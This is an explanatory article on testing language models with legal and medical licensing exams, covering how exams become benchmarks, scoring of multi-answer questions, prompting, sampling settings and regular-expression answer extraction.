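# Testing language models on legal and medical licensing exams: zero-shot accuracy and the scoring of questions with several correct answers

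## Licensing exams and how language models came to sit them

A licensing exam is one that people must pass, among other requirements, before they may practise a profession such as law or medicine. Since about 2020, researchers have also given questions from these exams to language models, which are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and write replies to users' text. The researchers report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. They often use zero-shot testing, in which they give the model only an instruction and the question, with no solved examples.

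Such a percentage is fairly easy to interpret when each question has one correct option. Some exams also contain questions with two or more correct options, and the same answers to these can produce quite different scores depending on how the marker treats partly correct answers. Regulators also designed these exams for people with years of training, which makes a model's score harder to interpret.

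### What a pass certifies

In the United States, three associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists jointly issue standards for professional testing. McKinley and Donahue (2023), writing in the magazine of the body that produces the US bar exam, draw on those standards to describe the purpose of licensing exams, which is to check that candidates have enough knowledge and skill for safe, unsupervised general practice at entry level. Licensing exams are therefore designed to test for minimum competence rather than to identify the best lawyers or doctors, and a candidate who scores far above the pass mark gets the same licence as one who barely passes.

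The exam also tests only a sample of the knowledge and skills a beginner needs. Cost and the number of candidates limit what a test can include, and McKinley and Donahue add that some skills are easier to observe in supervised training, one to one or in small groups. *Testing Basics*, a brief in the online collection of the legal-education organisation AccessLex, states that a pass is meant to show that a candidate meets a minimum threshold, but does not ensure that the candidate is adequately prepared.

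Regulators can accept that because they have other evidence. A candidate usually has a degree and often a period of supervised work, and in US law also undergoes a character investigation. Regulators occasionally even waive the exam. Washington State canceled a sitting of its bar exam in July 2026 because of technical problems at the venue. In September, 171 candidates took a makeup exam, while the state offered others admission without one (Hill, 2026, *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*). That offer makes sense only if the state gives some weight to the rest of a candidate's file. A language model has no such file, so its exam score has to be judged without that other evidence.

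### Three exams

Each US state and territory admits its own lawyers, but most use exam material from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit organisation. Its long-standing Uniform Bar Examination takes twelve hours over two days and combines multiple-choice questions, essays and performance tests, in which the candidate drafts a legal document from a supplied case file. The multiple-choice part is called the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE). According to NCBE's *Preparing for the MBE*, it has 200 questions, of which 175 count towards the score and 25 are on trial for future use. Each question has four options, and the candidate must choose the best one. McKinley and Donahue concede that the multiple-choice questions and essays test whether a candidate "knows how" to do something, whereas the performance test comes closer to having the candidate demonstrate it.

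The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination is now replacing the older exam. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 people completed the new exam in July 2026, and 52 jurisdictions are due to start using it by July 2028. It is shorter, at nine hours. NCBE's *Official Examinees’ Guide to the NextGen UBE* (2025) describes two multiple-choice formats. One asks for one option out of four, and the other, which the MBE never had, asks for two out of six. Standalone multiple-choice questions supply 49% of the total score. The rest comes from performance tasks and from sets of questions about a shared scenario, many of which require written answers.

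Doctors in the United States take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in three parts, called Steps. USMLE's *The Path to Licensure* places Step 1 typically in the second year of medical school and Step 2 in the fourth. Step 3 usually falls in the first year of residency, the supervised hospital training that follows the degree. The question counts in USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026) add up to roughly a thousand multiple-choice questions across the three Steps. Step 3 also has 13 or 14 computer simulations in which the candidate manages a patient's case. Candidates must have a medical degree and have passed the first two Steps before they can take Step 3. USMLE reports the results to state medical boards, which issue the licences, so that they can assess applicants from different schools by the same measure.

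China's National Unified Legal Professional Qualification Examination covers more professions than either, since judges, prosecutors, lawyers and notaries all have to pass it. Only 10% to 15% of candidates pass each year. It replaced an older judicial exam in 2018, under the Ministry of Justice's *Measures for the Implementation of the National Unified Legal Profession Qualification Examination* (2018). This exam also presupposes an education. The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice (2025) asks candidates for their degree certificates and, from those who qualify by experience, proof of three years' legal work.

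Candidates for the Chinese exam first take a multiple-choice test of two papers, and those who pass go on to a written test. Each multiple-choice paper has 50 one-point questions with one correct option and 50 two-point questions that have, or may have, several. The problem of scoring partly correct answers, which doesn't arise on the MBE, affects the two-point questions, which carry 200 of the 300 points.

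### The parts of a question

Test designers call a question, together with its options and its official answer, an item. The text that sets the problem comes first, often as a short story about a patient or a dispute. The options follow. The answer key lists the correct ones, and the wrong ones are distractors, so called because a good one attracts a candidate who half understands the matter. Here is an invented single-answer item, meaning an item with exactly one correct option:

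> Ten minutes after a bee sting, a 24-year-old man has hives, is wheezing, and his blood pressure is falling. Which drug should the doctor give first?
>
> (A) An antihistamine tablet
> (B) An injection of adrenaline into the thigh muscle
> (C) An intravenous antibiotic
> (D) An inhaled steroid
>
> Key: B

Option A is the most tempting distractor, and few candidates will be tempted by C. Antihistamines do relieve hives, so a candidate who recognises an allergic reaction but misses the danger to the man's breathing and circulation may well choose A.

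In a multi-answer item the key may hold two or more options, and the candidate has to find all of them. Another invented example, this time from the law of negligence:

> A shop's delivery driver, on his usual round, reads a text message at the wheel, runs a red light and injures a cyclist. Against whom does the cyclist have a good claim? Select all that apply.
>
> (A) The driver
> (B) The shop that employs him
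> (C) The friend who sent the message, not knowing that he was driving
> (D) The maker of the van, which had no defect
>
> Key: A and B

A candidate who marks only A has identified the careless person but forgotten that employers are generally liable for what their employees do on the job. This shows a gap in knowledge, but a smaller one than marking C and D would. The wording of the instruction also matters. With "Select all that apply", candidates must work out how many options are correct, whereas the instruction on the new US bar exam is to select two.

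### Zero-shot, few-shot and accuracy

To get a model's answer to the bee-sting item, a researcher types an instruction, the question and the four options into a single text, called the prompt. In a zero-shot test the prompt contains nothing else. In a few-shot test the researcher puts a few other items before the question, each with its correct answer, to show the model the task and the expected form of reply. Both methods leave the model itself unchanged, whereas training uses many examples to adjust the model's internal numbers before the test begins. A test is no longer zero-shot if a researcher has trained the model on the exam's own questions to prepare it for the test.

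The term "zero-shot" describes only what the researcher supplies for the test, not what the model was trained on. The training text will have included a good deal of law and medicine, and may have included some of the exam questions themselves, a problem researchers call contamination.

Accuracy is the number of items answered correctly divided by the number of items asked. A model that gets 130 of 200 items right has an accuracy of 65%. Scoring is mostly uncontroversial when each item has one correct answer, but items with several correct answers need a rule for what counts as "correct". For example, the rule determines whether a model that marks only A in the cyclist's case gets any credit.

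### Why researchers chose these exams

Researchers were drawn to these exams partly because the professions had already written the questions. Writing several hundred hard questions in law or medicine is slow and expensive. USMLE says that several hundred volunteer teachers, clinicians and members of the public serve on the committees that write and revise its material every year, and that at least two groups of experts review each question. NCBE tries its questions out on real candidates before it counts them, and McKinley and Donahue note that it rejects those that prove too easy or too difficult to help with a pass-or-fail decision. Few research groups could afford to do the same. However, USMLE keeps its live questions confidential and forbids candidates to reconstruct them from memory. It does publish more than 100 free sample questions for each Step, and researchers have relied heavily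 on samples of this kind.

Marking multiple-choice answers also takes little effort, since a program can compare letters with a key. On the written parts of the new bar exam, each answer is graded twice against a detailed rubric, and a grading lead in the jurisdiction reconciles the grades. A team that wants to test ten models on a thousand questions therefore has good reason to prefer multiple choice.

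The format also seemed able to test more than memory. McKinley and Donahue contrast a question that asks only for the wording of a rule with one that describes a dispute and asks for a lawyer's best next move. They find it hard to imagine a person without legal training getting the second kind right, even after a chance to study the rules. This is plausible for people, but it doesn't necessarily hold for a program that has processed far more legal text than any student could read. Much of the later argument about exam scores depends on that difference.

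Licensing exams also attract publicity because most people have some idea of what it takes to pass the bar, while few outside the field know what a score of 65% on a research dataset means.

### From 2019 to GPT-4

Early systems for answering exam questions were specialised. A typical one searched a collection of textbooks or statutes for relevant passages and then scored the options, and its builders first had to train it on thousands of exam questions. *JEC-QA* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gathered 26,365 questions from China's former judicial exam and from practice websites. The best systems it tested answered about 28% correctly, against 81% for skilled humans. In 2020, MedQA gathered questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan.

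With GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, a language model no longer had to be trained separately for each task. It could attempt many different tasks from an instruction or a few examples in the prompt. In the same year, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that included professional law and professional medicine. They tested GPT-3 on it in this way, without first training the model for the test.

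Testing language models on licensing exams drew public attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within weeks, Michael Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz had tested GPT-3.5, a model of the same generation, on MBE questions, but it did not pass. Tiffany Kung and colleagues gave ChatGPT USMLE sample questions that did not depend on images and reported results at or near the passing threshold for all three Steps. In March 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 and reported that it had passed a simulated bar exam.

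### From exam paper to percentage

Researchers assembled the exam questions, gave them to these models and calculated the scores themselves. No examining board registered the models or issued them results. The researchers' choices at each stage can change the final score.

If the cyclist's case comes from a real exam paper, someone first has to turn that paper into a dataset, a file that holds the text, options and key of every item. The researcher then writes a prompt around the item and sends it to the model. The model may reply with two letters, or with three paragraphs on employers' liability that end by naming the driver and the shop but give no letters. A program has to convert either reply into a set of options, a step known as answer extraction. Marking compares that set with the key, and the marks for all the items together give the percentage.

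To say that a model passed, the researcher must also compare its result with a pass mark, but regulators do not usually state pass marks as a share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. The new US bar exam, for instance, reports a single score between 500 and 750 that includes the written work, and each jurisdiction sets its own passing score within that range.

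## How a national exam becomes a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed marking rule, so researchers can compare models tested months or years apart. To make one from an exam, someone has to decide where to get the questions, which to discard, whether to rewrite any, and which to reserve for the test. These decisions usually have practical reasons, but most of the decisions also affect the final score.

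### Getting the questions

A benchmark named after an exam may contain few questions from it. For JEC-QA, a Chinese legal dataset from 2019, Zhong and colleagues collected 2,700 questions from the national judicial exams of 2009 to 2017 and 30,371 practice exercises from websites. After they removed duplicates, 26,365 questions remained, so at most about one in ten came from an official paper. Practice exercises can be easier or harder than real questions, and no examining board has reviewed them. A model's JEC-QA score therefore mostly reflects its performance on practice exercises, and it makes little sense to compare that score with the exam's pass mark.

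JEC-QA has 13,341 single-answer items and 13,024 multi-answer items, which is close to the mix in today's exam. The exam counts multi-answer questions double, while a benchmark normally counts every item once. On an even mix, a model that answers 60% of single-answer items and 30% of multi-answer items correctly would have an accuracy of 45%. With the exam's double weighting and no credit for partly correct answers, it would get 40% of the points.

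The multi-answer half greatly lowered the scores of the systems that Zhong and colleagues tested. Multi-Matching, the best system overall, scored 43% on the single-answer questions alone but about 14 points lower on the full set, where it had to choose from all 15 possible combinations of four options. Legal professionals scored only 3 points lower on the full set. A researcher who used only the single-answer half could therefore report a much higher score from the same dataset.

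Medical datasets draw on similar material. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) built MedQA from real and mock exam questions. It has 12,723 questions from the United States, 34,251 from mainland China and 14,123 from Taiwan.

Some of the exams are not licensing exams. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) uses Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical courses, whose candidates already have a medical degree. These exams have to separate good candidates from very good ones, so their questions may well be harder than a test of minimum competence requires.

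Some benchmarks also share questions. *LexEval* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2024) contains 14,150 questions in 23 tasks on Chinese law, including 500 from JEC-QA and 1,000 from the national legal exam. Most of the rest are unrelated to any exam. LawBench and AGIEval also reuse JEC-QA questions, so a mistake in JEC-QA can affect several results that look independent.

### Removing questions and options

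Duplicates do the most harm when researchers train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on another, because the model can learn the answer to a test question from a copy in the training part. Zhong and colleagues removed 6,706 questions as duplicates, a fifth of those they had collected. Pal and colleagues also looked for near copies by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one question into another. They kept a question out of the test set if it was more than 90% similar to another. A zero-shot test has no training part, so a duplicate only counts the same knowledge twice.

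Leaving out questions with pictures is a bigger loss. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023) describes a dataset from China's medical licensing exam. Its compilers collected 96,161 questions and kept 68,119 after removing duplicates and everything that relied on an image or a table. They also removed questions containing the words "graph" or "table". Pal and colleagues used a longer list of words to exclude questions, including "map", "equation" and "India". Their filter would remove a question about the most common cause of blindness in India, even though it needs no picture.

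Suppose a tenth of an exam's questions depend on a picture, and a model that cannot read images guesses a quarter of them correctly. If it gets 80% of the other questions right, it would score about 75% on the whole exam. Researchers who left out the picture questions would report 80%. Many current models can read images, so researchers have less need to leave these questions out than they did in 2023.

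To stay within the fair-use rules of copyright law, Jin and colleagues also deleted one wrong option at random from each American and mainland Chinese question, leaving four options where exam candidates see five. This raises the score expected from guessing from 20% to 25%, and it helps models that do better than guessing too. If a model gets 60 out of 100 five-option questions right, then in about 10 of the other 40 the deleted option will be the one it would have chosen, and it gets a second try.

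### Keeping only the difficult questions

Bazoge (2025) filtered the questions in *MediQAl* by difficulty. The multiple-choice questions come from a French website where students prepare for a national exam in their sixth year of medicine. Students who rank higher on that exam choose their hospital and specialty first.

Bazoge had three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral answer every question, and moved any question that at least one of them got right from the test set to the training and validation data. This left 4,343 of the 17,017 single-answer questions and 3,384 of the 10,617 multi-answer questions in the test set.

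Removing the questions that small models answered correctly makes strong models easier to tell apart, because their differences are hard to distinguish from noise when they all score above 90%. But the resulting percentage no longer resembles an exam mark. The three small models together had solved three quarters of the original pool, yet each would score about zero on the single-answer test set if it repeated its earlier answers. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, answered 73% of the single-answer test items correctly. If it also answered 95% of the removed items correctly, its score on the whole pool would be about 89%.

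The filter is also cruder than it looks. With five options, a blind guess is right one time in five. Three models guessing independently would therefore remove nearly half of the single-answer questions by luck alone:

1 − (4/5)³ ≈ 49%

Each multi-answer question has at least two correct options out of five, which leaves 26 possible answers, so three blind guesses would remove only about 11% of these questions. Some of the single-answer questions that Bazoge discarded as too simple were therefore probably not simple, and Bazoge filtered one test set much more strictly than the other.

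### Splitting the Japanese bar exam into statements

Cao, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *JBE-QA*, had a better source than most because Japan's Ministry of Justice publishes its past bar exams. They downloaded the papers for 2015 to 2024. The question format caused difficulty, however. A typical multiple-choice question gives three statements about a point of law and eight numbered options, each a different combination of true and false, so a candidate who misjudges one statement picks the wrong option.

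Cao and colleagues split these questions into 3,464 true-or-false items and had the models judge each statement separately. They dropped 52 questions that did not fit the new format, 46 of them on criminal law.

Splitting a question into its statements shows which ones a model gets wrong, which a single wrong option number does not. It also makes the task much easier, raising the chance of a correct guess from one in eight to one in two. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it gets all three right with probability *p*³. A model that is right on 90% of statements would then solve 73% of the original questions, and one at 80% would solve 51%.

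The JBE-QA scores also need care because they are not percentages of correct answers. Cao and colleagues report F1, which combines two proportions. Precision (*P*) is the share of the statements marked true by the model that really are true. Recall (*R*) is the share of the true statements that the model marks true. The formula is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

In JBE-QA, 47.6% of the statements are true, and random guessing gives an F1 of 0.488. But a program that answered "true" every time would have a precision of 0.476 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.645. Several of the 26 models in the study scored lower than that when given no examples. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.724. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.055, because it usually added an explanation to its answer and the researchers recorded any reply other than a bare 1 or 0 as "false".

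In *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, Shin (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the 2024 exam in its original format. Without examples, the model got 40% of the questions completely right and averaged 67 points out of 175, below the pass mark of 93. The two studies used different questions and different measures, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the format. The format probably explains much of it, though, since a model that was right on 74% of statements would solve about 40% of three-statement questions if its errors were independent.

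Shin also trained copies of GPT-4.1, so those results are not zero-shot. After training on JBE-QA's separate statements, the model averaged 64 points on the 2024 exam, slightly worse than without the extra training. After training on whole questions from the 2019 to 2023 exams, it averaged 92, although this set had far fewer items. Training on separate statements apparently did not help the model answer questions that combine them.

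### Choosing the test set

Dataset builders usually divide their questions into a training set, a small development or validation set for adjustments, and a test set. A zero-shot study does not need the training set, but researchers often still evaluate only on the official test set so that they can compare their results with earlier ones.

Many benchmark builders divide questions into training and test sets at random. Zhong and colleagues set aside a random 20% of JEC-QA for testing, so the test set should contain about the same large share of practice exercises as the rest. Pal and colleagues put all their mock tests into the training set and built the test set from real papers for one of the two Indian exams. Shin split the questions by year, which comes closest to the situation of a candidate who studies old exams and then takes a new one.

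Splitting a dataset into training and test sets can also change the mix of question types. *FrenchMedMCQA* (Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,105 questions from French pharmacy exams, of which 2,025 have several correct answers. Single-answer questions make up 27% of its training set but 52% of its test set. A model that gets 60% of single-answer questions and 30% of multi-answer questions right would score about 45% on this test set and about 40% on the whole dataset.

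For *CMB*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 280,839 questions from Chinese exams for doctors, nurses, pharmacists, technicians and medical students, then drew 400 at random from each of 28 categories to make the test. This stops the largest categories from dominating the average, but it gives the small ones a lot of weight. Nursing exams supply 6% of the collection and 14% of the test. Political science, which is part of the entrance exam for graduate study, counts as much as the licensing exam for physicians.

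A larger test set also makes the score more precise. The American part of MedQA has 1,273 test questions. For a model that scores 80%, the 95% margin of error from the choice of questions alone is about 2 percentage points. On a single exam paper of 200 questions, it would be between 5 and 6 points, enough to turn a narrow fail into a pass.

### The main datasets compared

Two of the measures in the table below are for questions with several correct options. Exact match gives one point if the chosen options are the same as the key and zero otherwise. The Jaccard score, which the two French papers call the Hamming score, divides the number of options that appear in both the answer and the key by the number that appear in at least one of them.

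| Dataset | Country | Exam | Size | Multi-answer items | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEC-QA | China | Former judicial exam, mostly practice exercises | 26,365 | 49% | Accuracy |
| LexEval | China | Mixed legal tasks, about a tenth from exam material | 14,150 | Present in JEC-QA, one of its sources | Accuracy; word overlap for written answers |
| JBE-QA | Japan | Bar exam, split into statements | 3,464 | None after splitting | F1 |
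| MedQA | United States, mainland China, Taiwan | Medical licensing, real and mock | 61,097 | None | Accuracy |
| MedMCQA | India | Postgraduate medical entrance, real and mock | 193,155 | Format allows them | Accuracy |
| CMExam | China | Medical licensing | 68,119 | 3% | Accuracy, weighted F1 |
| CMB | China | Exams for health professions and students | 280,839 | Some | Accuracy |
| FrenchMedMCQA | France | Pharmacy diploma | 3,105 | 65% | Exact match, Jaccard score |
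| MediQAl | France | Practice for the national ranking exam | 32,603, including 4,969 open questions | 38% of multiple-choice items | Accuracy, exact match, Jaccard score; other measures for open questions |

The share of multi-answer items in these datasets ranges from zero to about two thirds, so an average score across them would mix very different tasks. A model that failed every multi-answer item could still score 97% on CMExam, but at most 35% on the full FrenchMedMCQA dataset.

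### Wrong and outdated keys

All these scores depend on the answer key, and keys contain mistakes. A scanning program may misread a letter, or whoever wrote a practice exercise may be wrong. Examining boards sometimes void a question or accept a second answer after the exam, and a copy on a website may still have the original key.

Few dataset builders have measured how often this happens. Wang and colleagues used comments on the website that supplied much of their material, and deleted questions that users had marked as "problematic", "wrong question" or "incorrect". Their counts before and after this step differ by 358 questions, or 0.13% of the collection. The true error rate is probably higher, since mistakes that no user reported stayed in. Jin and colleagues had two doctors check 100 questions from each part of MedQA, and the doctors found enough evidence in the textbooks to answer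 88 of the American ones. This check tested the textbooks, so the other 12 questions may still have correct answer keys. Bazoge reports an error rate of 8.4%, but for the labels that sort his questions into "understanding" and "reasoning", not for the answers.

A question that every model gets wrong can still have a correct key. In one JBE-QA question, a man who lives alone burns down his own insured house to collect the insurance money and endangers the public. The models had to judge the statement that he is guilty of setting fire to an uninhabited building belonging to another person. None of the 26 models accepted it, and the best one reasoned that the house was his own and that he lived in it. The answer in the key is "true", and Cao and colleagues explain why it is right. Japanese courts count a building as uninhabited if nobody other than the offender lives there, and the penal code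 treats an owner who burns an insured building as if it belonged to someone else.

A filter like Bazoge's is likely to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a small model that picks the correct answer is marked wrong. It is also likely to keep truly difficult questions, and it doesn't separate the two kinds. If 2% of the original single-answer pool had wrong keys and the filter kept all of those questions, they would make up about 8% of the test set.

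An answer key can also become outdated. Before Japan lowered the age of adulthood from 20 to 18 in April 2022, a 19-year-old could generally cancel a contract made without parental consent. A statement to that effect in an older exam is false for contracts made today. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their answers do not update when the law changes. Medical advice changes too. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national advice on screening, recommended routine mammograms from the age of 50, and in 2024 it lowered the age to 40. MedMCQA includes questions from as far back as 1991, and *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, still uses it.

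If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a model that repeats the outdated rule may score higher. Keys for questions with several correct answers are more likely to be wrong, since a change to any one option makes the whole key wrong. If each option has a 2% chance of being out of date, independently of the others, about 8% of four-option keys will be wrong. Stating in the prompt which year's law to apply is a partial remedy. JBE-QA stores the exam year with every question, but Cao and colleagues did not include it in the prompt.

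## From the prompt to a recorded answer

One sentence in the prompt can tell a model which year's law to apply. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) uses six Japanese finance exams from 2026, including the first stage of the licensing exam for accountants. For that stage, the prompt gives the exam's name, subject and date, and states that the laws in force on April 1, 2026 apply. The question and its options follow, then an instruction to think step by step and finish with a line such as "Answer: 4".

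The wording of a prompt affects how well the model answers and how easily a program can read the answer. It is often hard to improve both at once.

### Asking for a letter or for reasoning

In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a stricter prompt to test 71 models on medical questions sorted by USMLE topic. The prompt describes the test as a closed-book exam and requires "ONLY ONE LETTER", with no other words, punctuation or explanation.

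A one-letter reply is easy to mark, but it prevents the model from working through the problem in writing before it answers. A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so written steps can affect the answer only if they come first. This matters little when the item asks for a single fact, but more when the model has to calculate a drug dose from a patient's weight and kidney function.

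Reasoning models partly avoid the problem. Their developers train them to write out their working before the reply, so an instruction to give one letter restricts only the reply. Many of these models have a setting for how much working they do. Sugiura and colleagues ran the models that had this setting at its lowest and highest levels, and every one scored better at the highest.

The prompt also has to fit the number of correct options. In the cyclist's case, a model that obeys an instruction to give one letter must leave out either the driver or the shop. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) told the models to "select all the correct ones and respond only with those answers" for multi-answer items. A prompt that also gives the number of correct options makes the task easier.

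China's legal exam includes both single-answer and multiple-answer questions. Researchers can use one prompt for all of them ("one or more options may be correct"), so that the model has to infer each question's type, or use a separate prompt for each type that specifies it. Separate prompts are closer to what human candidates experience, since the exam paper groups its questions by type.

### Sampling settings

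At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible token, and a program draws one of them. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If a token has probability *p*ᵢ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose a model gives option B 60% and option C 40%. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 69% and 31%, and at 0 the program always picks B. Another setting, top-p, limits the draw to the likeliest tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability, such as 90%.

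Researchers often set the temperature to 0, as Luo and colleagues did, to make repeated runs as similar as possible. This choice seems to have little effect on accuracy. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) varied temperature and top-p for four recent models on two general benchmarks and found no significant change in accuracy.

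Asking the same question several times can make more difference, at least with weak models. In *DiversityMedQA*, Rawat, Moon and colleagues (2024) asked their models each MedQA question five times and took the most common answer. On one set of questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, from 35% to 43%, while GPT-4o stayed close to 90%. A score from five votes is therefore not comparable with a score from single replies.

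When a question has several correct answers, the researcher must also decide whether to count votes for each option or for each complete answer. If one reply chooses A and B, another A and C, and a third B and C, each option has a majority, but no reply chose all three.

### Replies that stop too early

Researchers also limit how many tokens a model may write, partly to control costs. A reasoning model's working usually counts towards this limit, so the model can run out of tokens before it gives an answer. The program then has no answer to record, and the item normally scores zero, even if the model had already worked out the right option.

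Luo and colleagues limited replies to 3,000 tokens and set the models' reasoning to low. Sugiura and colleagues allowed 131,072 tokens, but five of their 12 models still reached the limit on some questions. One of these, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash, used about 43,000 tokens per question on average and scored 62.5% overall. GPT-6 Astra used about 4,800 and scored 93.6%. A limit of 3,000 would probably have cut off many of GPT-6 Astra's replies too, and its score would then have depended heavily on the limit.

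Replies cut off at the token limit could arguably be marked wrong, because human candidates who run out of time also lose marks. But each research team picks its own token limit, whereas an exam board announces one time limit for everybody, so readers need to know how many replies reached the token limit.

### Chatbots and programming interfaces

Most researchers send their prompts through an application programming interface (API), which lets their program exchange text with the model and control its settings. The public mostly uses chatbots, where the company chooses the settings and adds hidden instructions. When Kung and colleagues gave ChatGPT the USMLE questions, OpenAI offered it only as a chatbot.

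Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, both through the API and through the chatbots. They opened a new chat for every question, switched off memory, and disabled web search or told the model not to use it. Over nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On a selection of MMLU questions, it averaged 94.7% through the API and 93.2% through the chatbots.

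The gap between API and chatbot accuracy varied widely across models and tests. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, but only 75% as a chatbot. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, GPT-5.3 Instant scored three points higher as a chatbot. Wang and colleagues added published versions of the chatbots' hidden instructions to the API prompts, but this did not close the gap. The companies do not disclose exactly which version of a model runs in the chatbot, so some of the gap may come from differences between model versions.

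None of the nine benchmarks was a licensing exam. If the pattern on MMLU holds for exams, a model would score slightly higher through the API than as a chatbot without web search. With web search the chatbot might do better, since Sugiura and colleagues found that access to the web and a computer terminal raised the score of every model they tested.

### How a program reads the reply

For answer extraction, researchers usually rely on regular expressions, which are formal text patterns for finding strings such as "the answer is B". A typical extraction program works as follows:

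1. Search the reply with the most specific pattern.
2. If that finds nothing, try looser patterns in a fixed order.
3. If a pattern matches in several places, take the first match or the last.
4. Put the result into a standard form, for example capital letters in alphabetical order.
5. If every pattern fails, have a second model read the reply, pick an option at random, or mark the item wrong.

The published code for MMLU-Pro, a 2024 successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, tries three patterns in this order:

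```
answer is \(?([A-J])\)?
.*[aA]nswer:\s*([A-J])
\b[A-J]\b(?!.*\b[A-J]\b)
```

`[A-J]` stands for any one capital letter from A to J. The top pattern finds "answer is C" or "answer is (C)", and the middle one finds "Answer: C". In the bottom pattern, `\b` marks the edge of a word, so the letter has to stand alone, and the part in parentheses rules out any letter with another standalone letter after it. If the first two patterns find nothing, the program therefore records the last standalone letter in the reply. With ten options, "I" is a valid letter, so for a reply that ends "B is the option I would choose" the program records I. If it finds no letter, it picks an option at random.

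In *AutoMedPrompt*, Wu, Koo and colleagues (2025) extracted answers from replies to MedQA questions by taking the first match of a single pattern, `\b[A-E]\b`, with some manual checking. This works well for "C" or "C. Aspirin", but in the reply "A patient with these symptoms needs C", the first match is the article "A".

### One reply, five readings

Longer replies give these patterns more chances to go wrong. Take the cyclist's case with the options in a new order, so that A is the friend who sent the message, B the driver, C the maker of the van and D the shop. The key is now B and D. A model might reply:

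> A driver who runs a red light is careless, so B is liable. C is not, because the van had no defect. The shop is liable as the driver's employer. The correct answers are B and D.

That is the right answer, but only one of the five methods below records it.

| Pattern | Match used | Recorded answer | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\b[A-D]\b` | First | A | 0 |
| `\b[A-D]\b` | Last | D | 0 |
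| `\b[A-D]\b` | All | A, B, C, D | 0 |
| `answers are ([A-D])` | First | B | 0 |
| `answers are ([A-D, and]+)` | First, then every capital letter inside it | B, D | 1 |

The pattern in the bottom row keeps matching as long as the next character is an option letter, a comma, a space or a letter from the word "and". A later step extracts the capital letters.

A program that records only B makes a mistake that is easy to overlook, because it finds an answer in the reply, which keeps the count of unreadable replies at zero, and B is one of the correct options. The recorded result looks the same as that of a model that left out the employer. If a researcher used such a program on JEC-QA, where about half the items have several correct answers, even a perfect model could score little more than 50%.

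### Separators, order and rejected options

Models write the same pair of letters in many ways, including "B, D", "B/D", "(B) and (D)" and "BD". The pattern `\b[A-D]\b` finds nothing in "BD", because there is no word boundary between the two letters. Some programs convert the whole reply to capitals to accept "b and d". But this turns "and" into "AND", and a pattern that ignores word boundaries will then add an A to the answer.

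A program that compares answers as plain text treats "D, B" and "B, D" as different answers. Sorting the letters and deleting repeats solves this.

Options that the model mentions only to reject are harder to deal with, because neither the first match nor the last is always the model's answer. A model may write that the answer seems to be C, reconsider, and settle on B, so that the last match is its answer. But the first match is its answer if it chooses B straight away and then explains what is wrong with A and C.

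Luo and colleagues use a cautious program to extract answers. It looks for strong evidence, such as "Answer: C", and for weaker evidence, such as a letter alone on a line. It returns an error if these conflict or if the reply contains several candidate answers. This makes sense for single-answer items, but it would also reject a clear "B and D" on an item where both letters may be correct.

### Replies in other languages

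A pattern that works in English may fail in another language. The Portuguese for "The correct answer is B" is "A resposta correta é B", which begins with a standalone "A". The Chinese could be "答案是B。", with no space before the letter. Python, the programming language most researchers use for this work, treats Chinese characters as parts of words, so there is no word boundary between "是" and "B", and `\b[A-E]\b` finds nothing. Chinese and Japanese texts can also contain full-width letters, which look much like ordinary ones but have different character codes.

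In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) measured how much such errors can lower scores, using 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. GPT-5 appeared to solve 97.6% of them in English but only 80.0% in French. However, the extraction code, taken from a widely used page on the data-science website Kaggle, assumed English number formats, so it would read "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. Allowing for French formats raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points. Correcting mistakes in the questions, mostly in translation, raised it by another 8.4 and left French 1.2 points behind English.

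The code did not convert Bengali numerals into the digits used in the answer key, which was the main reason Google's Gemma 3 27B had scored 45% in Bengali. With better answer extraction and corrected questions, the model scored 91%.

Exam answers are usually letters, so the size of these effects does not carry over directly. But a few lines of code outside the model caused a large part of GPT-5's apparent weakness in French, even though GPT-5 was among the strongest models of its time.

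### What to do with unreadable replies

Suppose a model chooses the right option on 80% of single-answer items, but the program can't read its replies to 10% of the items, and those items are no harder than the rest. The score is 72% if the researcher marks the unreadable replies wrong, 74.5% on average if the program picks one of four options at random for each of them, and 80% if the researcher leaves those items out.

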